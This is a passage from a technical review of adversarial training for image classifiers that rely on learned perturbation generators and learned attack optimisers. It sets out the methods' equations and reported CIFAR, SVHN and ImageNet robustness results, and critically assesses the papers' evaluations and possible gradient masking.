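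$$x' = x+\varepsilon\tanh\!\big(g_\phi(u)\big)$$

The tanh function squeezes every output value into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying by ε keeps the perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Each batch then goes through three steps:

1. The generator perturbs the images, and the classifier computes its loss on them.
2. The generator's weights move in the direction that raises this loss, once or several times.
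3. The generator perturbs the images again, and the classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers the loss.

The classifier's gradient enters in the generator's update. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\phi L=\varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial \tanh(g_\phi(u))}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)$$

The last factor is the same gradient that PGD computes at every step, so the method saves time only if it updates the generator fewer times per batch than PGD takes steps.

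In one version of the 2026 attack *GENADA*, an iterative form of FGSM computes perturbations for the whole training set in advance, and the generator learns to copy them without further gradients from the classifier. This suits an attack on a frozen classifier, but in adversarial training the classifier keeps changing, so the stored perturbations would soon be out of date.

### From image to perturbation

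Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier from scratch together with a generator that receives the image. The classifier minimises, and the generator maximises,

$$F(\theta,\phi)=\sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L\big(\theta,\,x_i+\varepsilon\,G_\phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here G already includes the tanh. With λ = 1, clean and perturbed images count equally.

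The classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training could reach a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although a few more updates would have strengthened it. Wang and Yu therefore gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch. They also added a penalty to the classifier's loss, (γ/2)‖∇_φF‖² with γ = 0.01. The penalty discourages the classifier from moving to weights where the generator could quickly raise the loss again, which reduces the zigzagging that a lagging generator can cause.

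These additions offset much of the saving in computation. Each classifier update needs about nine forward-backward pairs through the classifier, compared with eleven for PGD-10 training. Five of the nine are for the generator, two are for the clean and perturbed images, and two are for the penalty. On MNIST, Wang and Yu ran five rounds of five generator steps per classifier update, or about 29 pairs. They report no training times.

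The baseline was a network of the same design trained with PGD-10. The table gives percentage accuracy under white-box attacks. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/256 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Generator | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 |
| | PGD-10 | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 |
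| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Generator | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 |
| | PGD-10 | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet ten times as wide | Generator | 91.32 | 73.77 | 49.55 |
| | PGD-10 | 83.50 | 67.92 | 60.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet ten times as wide | Generator | 80.21 | 57.21 | 30.27 |
| | PGD-10 | 66.68 | 45.54 | 38.36 |

Generator training always gave higher clean accuracy than PGD training. Under PGD-10 it did better only with the narrower CIFAR-10 network, where the PGD-trained baseline was poor even on clean images. (The paper's text has the opposite result for that network.) On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 19 points with PGD training but only 5 points with generator training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a generator-trained ResNet scored 96.34% on clean images, 91.51% under FGSM and 37.97% under PGD-10 at a budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-100,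 the narrower generator-trained network scored 70.99%, 41.86% and 18.25% respectively. PGD training gave higher accuracy under PGD in both cases.

The CIFAR figures may not be comparable with those in other papers. Wang and Yu rescaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, and for CIFAR-10 they don't specify whether the budget of 8/256 applies to the rescaled or the original values. If it applies to the rescaled values, it allows only half the usual change. This doesn't affect comparisons with their own baseline.

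They recommend the method mainly against black-box attackers. On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained ResNet scored 66.7% to 81.7% on FGSM and PGD examples computed on other networks, compared with 55.7% to 74.2% for the PGD-trained one. Much of that lead comes from higher clean accuracy. From their clean accuracy, the generator-trained classifier lost up to 24 points and the PGD-trained classifier up to 20. The most damaging examples for the generator-trained classifier came from an independent copy trained the same way.

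In the most revealing test, Wang and Yu froze each finished classifier and trained several new generators from scratch to attack it. The strongest, which took the image as input, cut the generator-trained ResNet's accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. The strongest new generator against the PGD-trained network cut its accuracy only from 75.30% to 70.15%. Training against one generator therefore protected less against other generators than training against PGD did. The generator-trained classifier had probably learned to resist the particular perturbations that its own generator produced as the two adapted to each other.

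The only attacks in the paper are FGSM, PGD-10, transferred examples and new generators. It does not include PGD with more steps or repeated random starts, a white-box attack with a different loss, gradient-free search, or AutoAttack, which came out a year later.

### From noise to perturbation

Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, used a generator that receives only random noise, expanding 640 random numbers into a perturbation the size of a CIFAR image. They argued that a generator fed a single image may overfit to one subtle change around it, and that noise leads to more varied perturbations. Because tanh had driven most values to the two extremes, they replaced it with clipping, which leaves values inside the budget unchanged and sets any value beyond it to the nearest limit. A weakness of clipping is that the gradient is exactly zero for any value it changes.

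The generator doesn't try to raise the classification loss. It tries to move the classifier's internal features, meaning the numbers just before its final layer. For a batch of clean images x and perturbed images x′, Baytaş and Deb compute the optimal-transport distance

$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\big\|f(x_i)-f(x'_j)\big\|_2^2$$

where f gives an image's features. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning the clean set of features into the perturbed set. T_ij is the amount moved from clean image i to perturbed image j, and every image carries an equal share. The generator maximises this distance, while the classifier minimises it together with the cross-entropy on perturbed images. No labels enter the generator's loss, but its gradient still passes through the classifier's feature layers.

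The distance compares whole batches, so it can miss changes to individual images. Suppose two clean images from different classes have features 0 and 1, and perturbation swaps these values. The classifier now gets both images wrong, but the distance is zero because the clean and perturbed batches contain the same features. The cross-entropy term has to detect such cases.

The generator gets one update per batch, so each batch takes roughly three forward-backward pairs through the classifier, plus the computation of the transport distance. Seven-step PGD training takes eight pairs. Baytaş and Deb claim on this basis that the method requires less computation, but they report no measured times.

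They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, with ε = 8/255 on all three datasets. The baseline is seven-step PGD training, and most of its CIFAR-10 results come from earlier work. The "CW" attacks use a loss from Carlini and Wagner based on the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest logit of any other class. The number after an attack's name is its number of steps, and "New AdvGAN" is a generator trained against the finished classifier. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

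| Attack | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, generator | CIFAR-100, PGD | SVHN, generator | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17 | 87.25 | 76.32 | 59.78 | 95.50 | 90.74 |
| FGSM | 79.99 | 62.64 | 51.63 | 32.70 | 80.37 | 64.50 |
| PGD-7 | 69.02 | 49.67 | 49.50 | 25.07 | 70.17 | 47.87 |
| PGD-10 | 65.24 | 47.33 | 49.15 | 23.49 | 67.13 | 44.23 |
| PGD-20 | 57.50 | 45.91 | 48.16 | 22.78 | 60.53 | 41.38 |
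| PGD-100 | 48.62 | 45.29 | 45.79 | 22.44 | 53.98 | 40.37 |
| CW-20 | 41.21 | 46.99 | 40.60 | 23.05 | 54.21 | 42.46 |
| CW-100 | 27.54 | 46.54 | 38.25 | 22.87 | 46.33 | 41.60 |
| New AdvGAN | 72.44 | 84.98 | 54.52 | 55.39 | 82.67 | 88.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained classifier is 18 points more accurate than the baseline under 10-step PGD but 19 points less accurate under 100-step CW. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 2 points but the generator-trained network's by almost 17, so the shorter attacks stopped well short of the worst perturbations. CW-100 lowers the generator-trained network's accuracy by 14 points more than CW-20, with no sign of levelling off, so 27.54% is probably still an overestimate of its robust accuracy.

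On the other two datasets, the generator-trained classifier stays ahead in every gradient-based test, but on SVHN its lead shrinks from 23 points under PGD-10 to 5 under CW-100. The method's best result is on CIFAR-100, but even there, an AdvGAN trained directly against the classifier left it with higher accuracy (54.52%) than one trained against an undefended network (52.19%). Direct access should make an attack stronger, so a reversal like this can be a sign of gradient masking, though the difference is small.

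A new AdvGAN also did more damage to the generator-trained classifier than to the PGD-trained one on all three datasets, which agrees with Wang and Yu's finding. PGD and CW examples transferred from an undefended CIFAR-10 network lowered the generator-trained classifier's accuracy from 94.17% to between 71% and 72%. In a similar test, the network Mądry and his co-authors trained in 2017 lost 1.3 percentage points.

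Baytaş and Deb ran no gradient-free attack, no AutoAttack and no adaptive attack designed around the transport distance. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used a refined single-step method to train the same architecture on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and that network scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Under CW-100, the generator-trained classifier scored 15 points below that AutoAttack result, and a stronger attack could only lower its score further. Training for robustness lowered the single-step network's clean accuracy to 79.81%.

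### How noise could help at all

Undefended classifiers have weaknesses common to many images. This partly explains why training on perturbations chosen without seeing the image can help against PGD, even though PGD tailors its perturbation to each image. NAG's perturbations depend on these shared weaknesses, as do those from a generator that Wang and Yu gave only the class label. That generator amounts to ten fixed patterns, one per class, but it cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.59% to 11.17%. Training on such patterns can remove the shared weaknesses, so that PGD can't exploit them either.

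The linear classifier used earlier, with weights (2, 2), shows the mechanism. One image is at (0.15, 0) and another, from the opposite class, is at (−0.15, 0). A generator that adds (0.1, 0.1) to both moves the first further onto the correct side of the decision boundary and the second onto the wrong side. The second image's logistic loss rises more than the first's falls, so the average loss increases from 0.554 to 0.574.

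If noise makes the generator output (0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, −0.1) with equal probability, the average loss is 0.564 at weights (2, 2) and (2, −2), but 0.559 at the robust weights (2, 0). The classifier can no longer lower its loss by flipping the sign of the second weight, as it did against a stale generator with a single output, so varied noise makes up for some of the lag. But the loss favors the robust weights only weakly. Moving from (2, 2) to (2, 0) lowers it by 0.005, whereas the same move would lower the loss by 0.1 against the worst perturbation for each image.

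Wang and Yu tested whether a generator's input matters by training CIFAR-10 classifiers alongside generators that received the image, noise or the label. The first column of numbers gives an undefended network's accuracy against each generator, where lower accuracy means a stronger generator. The second gives the accuracy under PGD-10 of a classifier trained alongside that kind of generator.

| Generator's input | Undefended network under this generator | Classifier trained with it, under PGD-10 |
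|---|---|---|
| Image, 8 filters | 31.07% | 33.56% |
| Image, 64 filters | 6.08% | 33.38% |
| Random noise | 45.27% | 35.16% |
| Class label | 11.17% | 37.70% |

The generators differed greatly as attacks, but the classifiers trained against them ended up within about four points of each other, and giving a generator the image brought no advantage. Wang and Yu suggest that the generators' similar output layers may explain this. Their main CIFAR-10 run, apparently with the same 64-filter design, reached 44.28%, eleven points more than the corresponding run in this comparison. That fits their remark that step sizes and the number of updates affected the result more than the generator's architecture.

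### Generator or regulariser

Baytaş and Deb also train the classifier to keep clean and perturbed features close together, which could produce robustness even with a poor generator. Their ablations change one component at a time, which gives some idea of how much each contributes. The figures are accuracies under PGD-20, with CW-20 in brackets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
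| Full method | 57.50% (41.21%) | 48.16% (40.60%) | 60.53% (54.21%) |
| Generator maximises cross-entropy instead | 52.01% (36.70%) | 42.28% (30.32%) | 29.29% (24.14%) |
| Classifier trained without the transport distance | 24.55% (21.09%) | 26.33% (8.98%) | 6.66% (7.06%) |

Removing the regulariser, the transport distance in the classifier's loss, lowers accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 by 33 points, while changing what the generator maximises lowers it by 5.5. On SVHN, changing the generator's loss lowers accuracy by 31 points, but removing the regulariser still has the largest effect on every dataset. All of these versions keep the generator, so the contribution of learned perturbations is unknown. A version with the regulariser and random noise within the perturbation budget would have isolated it.

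The regulariser's history also raises doubts, because Baytaş and Deb adapted its transport distance from feature scattering, a defence whose reported robustness fell sharply under stronger attacks.

To check that the generator kept producing varied perturbations, the researchers applied 100 of them to each CIFAR-10 test image. During training, the features of the perturbed images moved closer to those of the clean images, while their spread stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as growing robustness, but the same pattern would appear if the generator were falling behind the classifier.

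### A successor from 2025

Recent work on such generators seems to concentrate on attacks. *GENADA*, for instance, doesn't train a classifier to resist its perturbations. An exception is the Universal Adversarial Augmenter, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Power of Many*. Its generator takes the image as input and trains for ten epochs. Its weights are then frozen, and it serves as a fixed image transformation while the real classifier trains, instead of alternating updates with the classifier. This saves the computation of updating the generator during classifier training, and one generator can be used with many classifiers.

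Wang, Li and colleagues train the generator against a stand-in classifier. At the start of each epoch, they give the stand-in new random weights and freeze it, so that the generator can't adapt to one particular model. As they describe the procedure, the stand-in is never trained, so the generator learns to disturb untrained networks. It isn't clear why the same perturbations should be close to the worst ones for a trained network.

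The reported accuracy is nevertheless high. On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer wide residual network trained with the method reached 92.29% on clean images, 54.62% under FGSM, 48.83% under PGD and 46.92% under CW, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). Ordinary training gave 0.43% under PGD. The main comparison is with other ways of altering training images, such as blending or partly erasing them, and includes no PGD-trained classifier.

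Some of the figures suggest that the attacks weren't working properly. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 19.5% under FGSM but 30.46% under PGD, and accuracy on SVHN was 75.87% under FGSM but 82.46% under CW. PGD and CW are multi-step attacks, so they should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, which takes a single step. When they don't, either their settings are poor or the gradients they follow are misleading. With either explanation, the PGD and CW figures overstate robustness.

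Soft labels, which train the classifier to be less than fully confident in the correct class, may account for much of the gain. Wang, Li and colleagues added them to AugMix, a standard augmentation method that uses no generator or adversarial perturbations. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, apparently under FGSM, rose from 3.75% to 44.15%, within about ten points of the full method's FGSM score. Baytaş and Deb also softened their labels, but none of their ablations shows how much of the measured robustness came from that.

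## Generators that take the classifier's gradient as input

A generator that receives the classifier's gradient is less affected by lag than one that receives only an image or noise. But computing each gradient takes a forward and backward pass, which could instead be used for another PGD step. To be worth using, the generator must therefore improve the attack more per gradient than PGD does.

### Learning from the gradient alone

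Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained a generator whose only input is a gradient. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. The generator receives Δ, the gradient of this probability with respect to the image, and minimises

$$L_G=F_y\big(x+G(\Delta)\big)+c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term is small when the perturbation lowers the correct class's probability, and the second penalises large perturbations. The weight c replaces a perturbation budget. The generator produces enormous perturbations if c is too low and none if c is too high. At values in between, the perturbation size can vary from image to image. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage over FGSM, because some images are much easier to attack than others.

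Training alternates between one update to the generator and one to the classifier, whose loss weights clean and perturbed images equally. The generator's learning rate is a thousandth of the classifier's. This low rate should do less harm here than with a generator that sees only the image, because this one only has to learn a rule for turning gradients into perturbations.

The trained generator attacked frozen, undefended CIFAR networks more effectively than a single gradient step of the same size, as long as the perturbations were small. A learned rule can therefore make better use of one gradient than FGSM does.

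It is unclear whether the classifiers trained this way were robust, because Lee and colleagues attacked them only with an ℓ2 version of FGSM. These classifiers resisted that attack better than FGSM-trained ones did, whether the attack used the classifier's own gradients or another network's. But resisting a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did so and still failed completely under PGD.

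The measured benefit was on clean images. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over 50 runs was 80.33%, compared with 77.48% for ordinary training and 78.12% for FGSM training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 50.44%, 44.32% and 45.16%. Training against strong attacks usually lowers clean accuracy, so these gains suggest that the perturbations were mild. Lee and colleagues also chose the settings for this comparison based on performance on validation images, which would favour a high c.

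Training with this method took three to four times as long as training with single-step FGSM. If FGSM training takes two forward-backward passes per batch, that is roughly as long as training with five to seven steps of PGD.

### Adding gradients one at a time

Jiang and colleagues varied what the generator receives while keeping the classifier, a 34-layer wide residual network, the same. Writing ∇L(x) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, their three generators compute

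$$\begin{aligned}\text{image only:}\quad &\delta=g(x)\\ \text{image and gradient:}\quad &\delta=g\big(x,\nabla L(x)\big)\\ \text{two-step:}\quad &\delta_0=g\big(x,\nabla L(x)\big),\quad \delta=\Pi\big[\delta_0+g\big(x+\delta_0,\nabla L(x+\delta_0)\big)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The two-step version is a small recurrent network that applies the same weights twice and can correct its first guess the second time.

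The generator and the classifier train together much as in the image-only methods. With the image-and-gradient generator, each batch starts with an extra forward and backward pass on the clean images to compute the gradient. The loss on the perturbed images then updates both networks.

The table gives accuracies in per cent at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Each figure for a generator-trained classifier is the lowest of five runs. "Own generator" means that the generator used in training attacks the finished classifier.

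| Dataset | Training | Seconds per epoch | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | Own generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 1,310.8 | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | – |
| | Image only | 293.7 | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| | Image and gradient | 617.5 | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 49.68 |
| | Two-step | 805.1 | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 52.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 1,354.8 | 62.68 | 23.75 | 22.06 | 25.95 | – |
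| | Image and gradient | 623.1 | 62.18 | 28.67 | 26.69 | 29.65 | – |
| | Two-step | 824.7 | 60.95 | 31.03 | 29.75 | 32.28 | – |

When the generator did not receive the classifier's gradient, the trained classifier had no robustness. Giving the generator one gradient raised the classifier's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 to 51%, and giving it a second added three percentage points.

The last column helps show whether a classifier resists only its own generator. The classifier trained with one gradient scored 49.68% against its generator and 47.72% under PGD-100, a gap of about two points. For the two-step version, the gap was 0.6 points. Judging by PGD, then, the classifiers' robustness wasn't limited to their own generators' perturbations.

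The CIFAR-10 comparison with PGD training is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues timed PGD training themselves but took its accuracy from published results for a network by Mądry and his co-authors. The baseline therefore has no PGD-100 or CW figure, and the one-gradient classifier's PGD-100 score is less than a point above the baseline's PGD-20 score. On CIFAR-100 the team trained the baseline themselves, and training with either generator gave accuracy 3.7 to 7.7 points higher under all three attacks.

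The one-gradient version was only 2.1 times as fast as PGD-10, although it needs about two forward-backward pairs through the classifier per batch and PGD-10 needs eleven. The generator itself is a large network, with three residual blocks that work at full image resolution. Even the image-only version, which needs no extra classifier passes, took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a faster generator that shrinks the image internally, which cut the time per epoch from about 620 seconds to 480. On CIFAR-10, its classifier scored slightly higher under PGD-20, at 53.02%, but only 42.72% under CW. The larger generator's classifier had scored higher under CW than under PGD. Changing only the generator can therefore leave accuracy almost the same under one attack and lower it by ten points under another. On CIFAR-100, the faster one-gradient version scored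 26.58% under FGSM and 27.37% under PGD-20, although twenty steps should do at least as much damage as one.

To rule out gradient masking, Jiang and colleagues checked that more PGD steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, that very large budgets lowered it to zero, and that transferred examples were weaker than direct attacks. They also tried 100,000 random perturbations per image, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. These checks would catch severe masking but not milder forms. They didn't run AutoAttack, and random noise is a far weaker test than a gradient-free search that keeps the changes that help. Their PGD attack also started within 0.0001 of the clean image, almost exactly where the generator's first gradient is computed. If training had distorted the gradients around clean images, the attack would have started inside the distorted region.

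Jiang and colleagues also combined the one-gradient generator with adversarial interpolation training, which moves an image's internal features towards those of a second image and changes the training label as well. Their CIFAR-10 classifier scored 79.20% under PGD-100 and 73.46% under 100-step CW, which is hard to believe. Four years later, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under AutoAttack, with 300 million synthetic images. PGD and CW are weaker tests than AutoAttack, but scores this high from a much smaller training run suggest that the two attacks missed many adversarial examples.

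### A learned starting point

In the designs so far, the generator's output is the perturbation. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, used the output only as a starting point and let the classifier's real gradient decide the final step. Their method, FGSM-SDI, computes

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,g\big(x,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x)\big),\qquad \delta=\Pi\big[\eta+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x+\eta)\big]$$

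The generator takes the image and the sign of the classifier's gradient at that image, and outputs a starting perturbation η within the budget. The method then takes an FGSM step of size α from η and applies the projection Π to bring the result back into the budget, which gives the final perturbation δ. The learned start η replaces the random start used in a popular form of FGSM training, here called random-start FGSM.

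The generator learns from the loss at the end of this process. The sign function is flat almost everywhere and passes no learning signal back, so the signal reaches the generator only through η itself, at pixel values that the projection leaves unchanged.

FGSM-SDI takes three forward-backward passes per batch, two for the perturbation and one for the classifier's weights. Jia and colleagues also updated the generator once every 20 batches, which raises the average to about 3.1. PGD-10 takes eleven, so FGSM-SDI should be about 3.5 times as fast. Measured speed-ups on CIFAR-10 were 3.2 and 3.6, close to this estimate because the generator is small, with only two convolutional layers and one residual block.

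Updating the generator every 20 batches also gave higher accuracy under attack than updating it either more often or less often. A delay matters less in FGSM-SDI than with an image-only generator, because the generator's input and the final step both use the current classifier.

Jia and colleagues compared FGSM-SDI with ten-step PGD training under the same schedule. The table gives results for each method's most accurate checkpoint under PGD-10, at a budget of 8/255. The 18-layer networks are ResNets, and Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

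| Dataset and network | Training | Minutes | Clean | PGD-50 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | PGD-10 | 265 | 82.32 | 52.60 | 51.08 | 48.68 |
| | FGSM-SDI | 83 | 84.86 | 52.18 | 51.00 | 48.50 |
| CIFAR-10, wide 34 layers | PGD-10 | 1,914 | 85.17 | 54.87 | 53.84 | 51.67 |
| | FGSM-SDI | 533 | 86.40 | 54.60 | 53.68 | 51.17 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | PGD-10 | 284 | 57.52 | 28.87 | 28.85 | 25.48 |
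| | FGSM-SDI | 99 | 60.67 | 30.60 | 27.15 | 25.23 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18 layers | PGD-10 | 1,833 | 43.60 | 19.86 | 17.50 | 16.00 |
| | FGSM-SDI | 565 | 46.46 | 22.76 | 18.54 | 17.00 |

Under AutoAttack, FGSM-SDI was never more than half a point below PGD-10 training, and its clean accuracy was always higher. On ImageNet at the same budget, FGSM-SDI scored 21.61% under PGD-50 after 66.8 hours of training, while PGD-10 training scored 21.17% after 211.2 hours. This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned attacker can save time without giving up robustness. PGD scores alone would overstate the method's robustness, though, because on CIFAR-100 it was 1.7 points ahead under PGD-50 but 1.7 points behind under CW.

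FGSM-SDI's advantage over simpler single-step training depends on the training schedule. Random-start FGSM lost all its robustness during a 110-epoch run on CIFAR-10. In a 30-epoch run with a learning rate that rose and then fell, it reached 42.92% accuracy under AutoAttack in 15 minutes, compared with 46.21% in 23 minutes for FGSM-SDI and 46.83% in 71 minutes for PGD-10. According to *FastAT Benchmark*, by 2026 several single-step methods without a generator also approached or exceeded the robustness of PGD training in a fraction of the time.

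#### Which input matters

Jia and colleagues removed each of the generator's inputs in turn on CIFAR-10. They kept the final FGSM step throughout, so every version used at least one real gradient. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, and "last" is the one at the end of training.

| Generator's input | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-50 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Best | 73.34 | 41.66 | 42.31 | 36.72 |
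| | Last | 89.64 | 7.59 | 4.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient sign only | Best and last | 86.08 | 47.97 | 48.49 | 44.26 |
| Both | Best | 84.86 | 52.18 | 51.00 | 48.52 |
| | Last | 85.25 | 51.79 | 50.29 | 47.91 |

The image-only start was no better than random noise. Random-start FGSM scored 37.07% at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at the end, almost the same as the image-only generator.

A start learned from the gradient sign alone was much better, but only as good as two-step PGD, which also computes two gradients. Training with two-step PGD gave 44.47% under AutoAttack. The generator improved on this only when it also received the image, by about four points. This may be because the same sign pattern calls for different starts on different images. The generator may use the image to estimate, for instance, where the loss surface curves.

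Those four points may partly reflect a weak baseline. The two-step version of PGD used steps of half the budget, and a four-step version, which scored 45.11%, used steps of a quarter of the budget. With such steps, a pixel value starting from the clean image reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. PGD-10, with its usual step of 2/255, can change direction and still reach the limit. Larger steps might have narrowed the gap, but Jia and colleagues don't report any.

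### Spending more for a stronger attack

Other learned attackers compute as many gradients as PGD-10, so they can't save time at a given number of steps. They are designed to use these gradients better and make the classifier more robust than PGD training does.

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, first tested whether a better attack would improve adversarial training. On MNIST, they replaced PGD's fixed step size with a search for a good step size at every step. Training with this attack raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. Because the search takes a lot of computation, they then trained a recurrent network to choose the updates instead.

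The network treats each pixel value separately. It receives the gradient g_t at that value and keeps a memory h_t of ten numbers from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t=\tanh(Vh_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=\tanh(Ug_t+Wh_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(x_t+\delta_t)$$

V and U hold ten weights each and W holds a hundred, so the attacker has 120 parameters. It uses the same ones for every pixel value in every image. The network omits the usual constant terms because they would make it keep changing an image even after the gradient had fallen to zero at a maximum.

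The attacker's training objective adds up the losses after each of the ten steps, weighting the loss after step t by t. The last step counts most, but raising the loss early also increases the objective. Against a PGD-trained network with 16 layers (VGG-16), ten learned steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten steps of PGD and 40.75% for a hundred. Forty learned steps lowered it to 40.70%, about the same as a hundred steps of PGD.

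Xiong and Hsieh also applied it to TRADES, a training loss that adds a penalty to the clean loss when the outputs on clean and attacked images differ. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy across five attacks: PGD-10, PGD-100, 100-step CW and two learned attackers.

| Training | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, lowest | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 81.11 | 40.75 | 86.28 | 45.13 |
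| Learned optimiser | 81.22 | 42.89 | 85.92 | 45.98 |
| TRADES with PGD-10 | 78.08 | 45.94 | 85.89 | 52.68 |
| TRADES with learned optimiser | 80.76 | 47.23 | 84.21 | 54.11 |
| Jang and colleagues' generator | 77.47 | 34.27 | 85.30 | 44.19 |

The gains of one to two points required 2.2 to 2.3 times the training time. PGD training with more than twenty steps would take about as long, but every method in the comparison used ten. The result therefore shows that better solutions to the inner maximization problem help, but it doesn't show that learning is the fastest way to find them.

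The last row is the generator from *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao, Hong and Lee, 2019). As Xiong and Hsieh describe it, a convolutional network with 500,944 parameters produces the perturbation iteratively, using the sequence of gradients it has received so far, which should make the attacks stronger and more varied than a one-step generator's. In Xiong and Hsieh's runs, an epoch took 1,972 seconds, 16 times as long as PGD training. The resulting classifiers were less robust than PGD-trained ones, by 6.5 points on VGG-16 but only 0.9 on the wide network, so the choice of classifier mattered. Xiong and Hsieh, who were proposing a competing method, used the original code and recommended settings but may not have tuned them for a different classifier.

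#### Choosing among known steps

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) restricted the learned attacker further. At each of ten steps, the attacker chooses a step size and one of seven standard moves, rather than outputting pixel changes itself. The moves are the gradient, its sign, a version of each with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and no move. There are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, possible sequences of moves, not counting step sizes, and PGD is one of them.

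The choice depends on the current gradient. The attacker multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix W_q and compares the result with a learned vector w_o for each move o:

$$e_o=(W_q\nabla L)^{\top}w_o$$

A higher score makes a move more likely. The step size is an average of five fixed values, weighted by similar scores. After each classifier update, one gradient step adjusts the attacker's parameters to raise the loss.

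The ten passes through the classifier still take up most of the computation. Ten steps took 157.6 seconds with the learned attacker and 147.1 with PGD, a difference of 7%, which fell to about 5% in a full training run. On four published robust networks, ten learned steps with the wider choice of step sizes lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than PGD-10. Twenty learned steps lowered it slightly more than 100 steps of PGD did, by at most 0.15 points.

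Training with the learned attacker gave correspondingly small gains. On CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 55.03% for TRADES, and from 54.04% to 54.86% for a method that also perturbs the classifier's weights during training.

A2's advantage over plain PGD training is less certain. Xu and colleagues report that the PGD-trained network has 87.30% accuracy on clean images and 47.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.54% and 48.36% for the A2-trained one. But Jiang and colleagues quote the same two baseline figures for the network from Mądry and his co-authors, with the second measured under 20-step PGD. The match suggests that at least one baseline figure is attached to the wrong attack or network. In Xu and colleagues' other tests, A2 gained 7.6 points under FGSM, 2.0 under PGD-20 and 0.4 under CW, so its benefit shrank as the tests became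 harder.

### Does the real gradient explain the robustness?

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the widest network in each study. Gradient calls are those needed to compute a perturbation and exclude the pass that updates the weights. A dash marks a missing test.

| Method | Gradient calls per batch | Time relative to PGD-10 training | Clean | PGD (steps) | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
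| Lee and colleagues | 1 | – | 80.33 | – | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, image only | 0 | 0.22 | 94.53 | 0.01 (20) | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, image and gradient | 1 | 0.47 | 85.84 | 47.72 (100) | 53.50 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, two-step | 2 | 0.61 | 85.35 | 52.12 (100) | 57.07 | – |
| FGSM-SDI | 2 | 0.28 | 86.40 | 54.60 (50) | 53.68 | 51.17 |
| A2 | 10 | 1.05 | 84.54 | 54.68 (20) | 51.17 | 48.36 |
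| Learned optimiser | 10 | 2.20 | 85.92 | 45.98 (100) | 47.26 | – |
| Jang and colleagues' generator | 10 | 16.1 | 85.30 | 44.35 (100) | 44.19 | – |

The times for the last two methods come from runs on VGG-16, and the time for A2 from training that also perturbed the weights.

The two controlled comparisons support part of the hypothesis that robustness survives as long as the attacker uses the classifier's real gradient every time it produces a perturbation. When Jiang and colleagues removed the gradient from the generator's input, accuracy under PGD fell from 51% to zero. When Jia and colleagues did the same, accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training fell from 48% to zero.

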